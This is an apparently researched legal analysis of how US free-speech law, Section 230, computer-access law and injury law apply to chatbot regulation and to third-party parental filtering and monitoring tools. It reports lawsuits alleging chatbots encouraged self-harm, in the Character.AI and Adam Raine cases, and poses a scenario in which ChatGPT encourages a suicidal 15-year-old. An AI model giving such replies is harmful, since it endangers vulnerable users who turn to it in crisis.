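*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. The majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts in a feed, so a government needs a special justification for interfering.

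The majority said it wasn't dealing with feeds that respond only to what users do. In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that this weakens AI providers' position because a chatbot mainly answers prompts. The argument has some force, but the Court only left the question open, and a chatbot's answers also depend on how its developer trained it.

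### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The best-known ruling comes from the lawsuit that Sewell Setzer's mother brought against Character.AI. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* noted in July 2026 that courts still hadn't given definitive guidance.

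The free-speech group FIRE wanted a higher court to review Conway's order. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that developers make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model, and that the model's output carries those decisions to the user. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also treats output as speech and warns against letting the government decide what an AI may say. Critics reply that a model strings together likely words without meaning to communicate anything.

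That criticism doesn't apply to a provider's written safety policy. When people at a company decide that its chatbot shouldn't praise fasting, their choice is much like a social network's decision to ban certain posts. If *Moody* protects chatbots at all, it probably protects these policies.

Providers that claim a chatbot's replies as their own speech risk being held liable for them. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability for content that other people create. In 2024, a federal appeals court allowed part of a lawsuit against TikTok over a ten-year-old's death to proceed. The court relied on *Moody* to conclude that the app's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. An AI provider that called every reply its own speech would find it similarly hard to argue that someone else was responsible for a harmful one.

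### How would each duty fare?

The outcome depends heavily on which test a court applies. A law that favours or restricts speech on particular subjects usually faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the law is narrowly written and serves a compelling interest. A law that burdens speech without singling out subjects usually faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to meet. A law that doesn't restrict speech needs only a rational basis, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some rules on platform design are in this group.

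The most relevant ruling on account delegation is *NetChoice v. Hilgers*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska. A Nebraska law required social media companies to check users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor opened an account, and let parents read the minor's posts and messages. In June 2026, the court blocked the age checks and the consent rule. It found that the law favoured some subjects over others because it exempted sites devoted mainly to career opportunities. It also found that the law kept minors from far more speech than the evidence of harm could justify.

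But the court left in force the duty to show parents the messages, because NetChoice, a technology trade group, hadn't shown that this duty was "constitutionally offensive". NetChoice didn't challenge the duties to let parents control settings and limit time.

This ruling is encouraging for account delegation, which would move a user's conversations to a tool without changing what the chatbot may tell her. But it is preliminary and comes from a trial court. It also concerns parents reading messages on social networks, whereas delegation would let a company read the conversations. A teenager could argue that monitoring deters her from asking about religion or sexuality, and minors have speech rights too. Her argument would be weaker under the Senate version of Sammy's Law, which lets her refuse.

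Sammy's Law has exemptions similar to Nebraska's, covering services that mainly sell goods or professional services and some that mainly provide news. The Nebraska court upheld the message-viewing duty despite the exemptions, so they may matter less when a duty doesn't keep anyone from speaking. The bill's list of 14 harms might be a bigger legal problem, because it lets a safety company tell parents about some subjects and not others, which the company could argue restricts its own speech.

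Delegation also avoids some of the rules that courts have rejected. The Cato Institute credits the bill for not relying on broad age checks. In February 2026, a federal court blocked a Virginia law that set daily time limits for minors on social media, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026). A family could choose to set the same limit with a delegated tool.

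A requirement to allow in-line filtering is more vulnerable to legal challenge because the filtering changes what the user receives. A provider could argue that the law makes it rebuild its product so that another company can edit its speech. Supporters can answer that the user or her parent chooses the filter, and the Supreme Court has long been sympathetic to such choices. In 1970, it upheld a law that let people order companies to stop sending them mail they found sexually provocative. In 2000, it struck down limits on sexual cable channels, partly because another rule already required cable operators to block a channel at a household's request. In 2004, it suggested that filtering software was a less restrictive way to protect children than criminal penalties for websites.

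None of those cases forced a company to admit an outsider's software, although the cable operators had to do the blocking themselves. A court might accept a similar duty for chatbots if the filter could only block replies and a notice identified who had blocked them. A duty to allow tools that rewrite replies would be much harder to defend, because the provider's app would then display words that neither the provider nor its model had chosen. A tool that only sent the chatbot a warning, as in the MindGuard experiment, would probably avoid that problem. The law should also let people filter for any reason. If it opened the interface only to filters for self-harm and eating disorders, it would favour particular subjects, which could lead a court to apply strict scrutiny.

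Fair developer access raises the fewest free-speech problems, since it mainly regulates whom a company sells to. A provider could cite a 2023 ruling that Colorado couldn't force a web designer to create wedding websites with messages she rejected. But a provider that sells the same model to thousands of customers would have to explain what message it was rejecting when it refused a safety company.

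### What protects toolmakers now?

A separate part of Section 230 protects those who give others the "technical means to restrict access" to material they consider violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". EFF's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), which two other civil-liberties groups joined, argues that Congress meant this provision to protect tools that give users more control. Section 230 also requires internet services to tell new customers that parental filters are available, but it doesn't require them to connect one.

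The leading ruling came in 2009 from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Zango, which distributed software that showed advertisements, sued the security company Kaspersky for blocking its programs. The court held that the provision protected Kaspersky, even though Zango thought its programs were harmless. One judge worried that a company could abuse this protection to block its competitors.

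In a case the same court decided in 2019, Enigma Software accused its rival Malwarebytes of trying to win customers by flagging Enigma's products as potentially unwanted. The court held that the provision doesn't protect a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. If Google offered a filter that blocked harmless ChatGPT replies in order to steer families towards Gemini, it couldn't count on Section 230 for protection.

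Both cases concerned software that blocked something, so they help makers of in-line filters more than makers of monitors. A monitor that reads a teenager's chats and alerts her father doesn't restrict her access to anything. Section 230 also leaves wiretap law in force, which matters to any company that reads other people's messages.

Even toolmakers with a good defence may face long lawsuits. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is "a defense to liability—not immunity from suit", according to MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A company that fails to get a case dismissed on this ground therefore can't appeal immediately. EFF warns that services without Meta's money will also have to pay to keep litigating.

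Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, went to federal court in May 2024 to establish whether Section 230 also protects a tool from the platform it works on. He planned to release Unfollow Everything 2.0, a successor to the extension that Facebook had forced Louis Barclay to withdraw. The new version would also have let users donate data to a study of their well-being. He asked the court to declare that Section 230 protected him or, if it did not, that the tool broke neither Meta's terms nor the laws on computer access.

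Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case that November without deciding any of this. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Immunity Suit From Maker of Facebook ‘Unfollow’ Tool* (2024) explains that Zuckerman hadn't built the extension, so the judge couldn't know how it would work with Facebook. Zuckerman could have sued again later, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as concluded. A developer who wants a ruling may have to build the tool first and risk being sued.

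Computer-access law is a further obstacle. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, whose service reached Facebook through users' accounts. The legal news site Mondaq summarises the decision as allowing a platform to revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords. A company that keeps connecting after a warning letter can break the federal law against hacking.

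A newer decision protects some tools. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against the assistant, holding that the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, received instructions, and acted through the user's computer.

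By the same reasoning, a browser extension that reads ChatGPT on a family's laptop would be safer than a monitoring company that logs in from its own servers. A legal right of access would help toolmakers most with account delegation, because data would move directly between two companies' servers. The Perplexity ruling also left contract claims open, so a provider could still sue over its terms of service. An access law should state that such terms can't override a family's permission.

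### Who answers when a filter fails?

Suppose an access law has passed and the 15-year-old's father connects an in-line filter to her ChatGPT account. She writes that she wants to die. The filter lets through both her message and a reply that encourages her, and she injures herself.

The family would have a claim against OpenAI because its model wrote the reply. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* reports that plaintiffs in similar cases have relied on negligence, wrongful death and product liability. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The same week, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of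 a 15-year-old.

OpenAI would have several defences. In the Adam Raine case, it said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and hadn't caused his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow who sued has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

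Liability may depend largely on whether ChatGPT is a product. If it is, the family could win by proving a defect, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and that description could decide the issue if a court accepts it, according to the National Law Review. Tech Justice Law reads Conway's order as treating Character.AI's model as a product. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

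The claim against the filter's maker would probably be harder to prove. Even the best filters miss about one dangerous message in ten, so a single miss doesn't prove carelessness. The family would need other evidence, such as the release of an untested update or advertising that claimed accuracy the company couldn't support. Under American injury law, those who take on someone's protection must generally use reasonable care, particularly if others rely on them. A father who stopped checking his daughter's chats because he trusted the app could argue that the company owed her that care. Section 230 would be a doubtful defence because he would be suing over the tool's failure to block something.

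The father is unlikely to face a lawsuit, but if he had ignored earlier alerts, both companies would say he shared the blame. Cato would prefer the law to hold parents rather than software companies responsible for children. That seems fair when a parent ignores an alert, but parents can't act on alerts they never received.

Now suppose ChatGPT gives the girl a crisis line, but the filter blocks the reply because it mentions suicide. The mistake is clearly the toolmaker's, not OpenAI's, yet Section 230 might protect the toolmaker better here than in the first case because its software was restricting material. The family could argue that nobody considers a crisis line objectionable, but the toolmaker could answer that its classifier labeled the reply objectionable.

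A practical solution would be to let providers show crisis contacts in a part of the screen that filters can't block. This would also keep an outside tool from making a provider break a rule like the KIDS Act's requirement to give out crisis lines.

### Would providers shift the blame?

Many states let juries divide blame by percentage, and in some of them each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose a jury sets the girl's damages at $10 million and assigns 60% of the blame to the provider, 30% to the toolmaker and 10% to her father. If the toolmaker is bankrupt and has no insurance, she might collect only $6 million. Without the filter, the jury might have assigned more of the blame to the provider, so providers would have a financial reason to blame the filter.

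Sammy's Law would do little to protect AI providers from liability. Its indemnity clause protects platforms only from damages "arising from transferring user data" to a safety company, and only if they have followed the law in good faith. If thieves stole a girl's chats from her monitoring company, her family probably couldn't recover damages from the platform. But the clause doesn't cover harm from a chatbot's own reply, or from a tool that changes the wrong setting. The FTC could still take action against the platform, and the clause doesn't protect toolmakers.

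The clause is reasonable for account delegation, because a company that must hand over data shouldn't be liable for the recipient's carelessness. In-line filtering would need a different rule. Providers should be protected from liability when a filter wrongly blocks a good reply, but not when their own model writes a dangerous one. The law could also say that connecting an outside tool doesn't reduce a provider's duties, and bar providers from making families waive legal claims in exchange for access.

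Under such a rule, providers would be liable only for what their own product did, as they would if the family had no filter. This answers the objection that they would pay for the mistakes of companies they hadn't chosen. The stronger objection is that a small toolmaker could lose everything in one lawsuit. Unlike Europe's open banking rules, Sammy's Law doesn't require toolmakers to carry insurance. Compulsory insurance would raise the price of the tools, but it would give an injured child a better chance of compensation.
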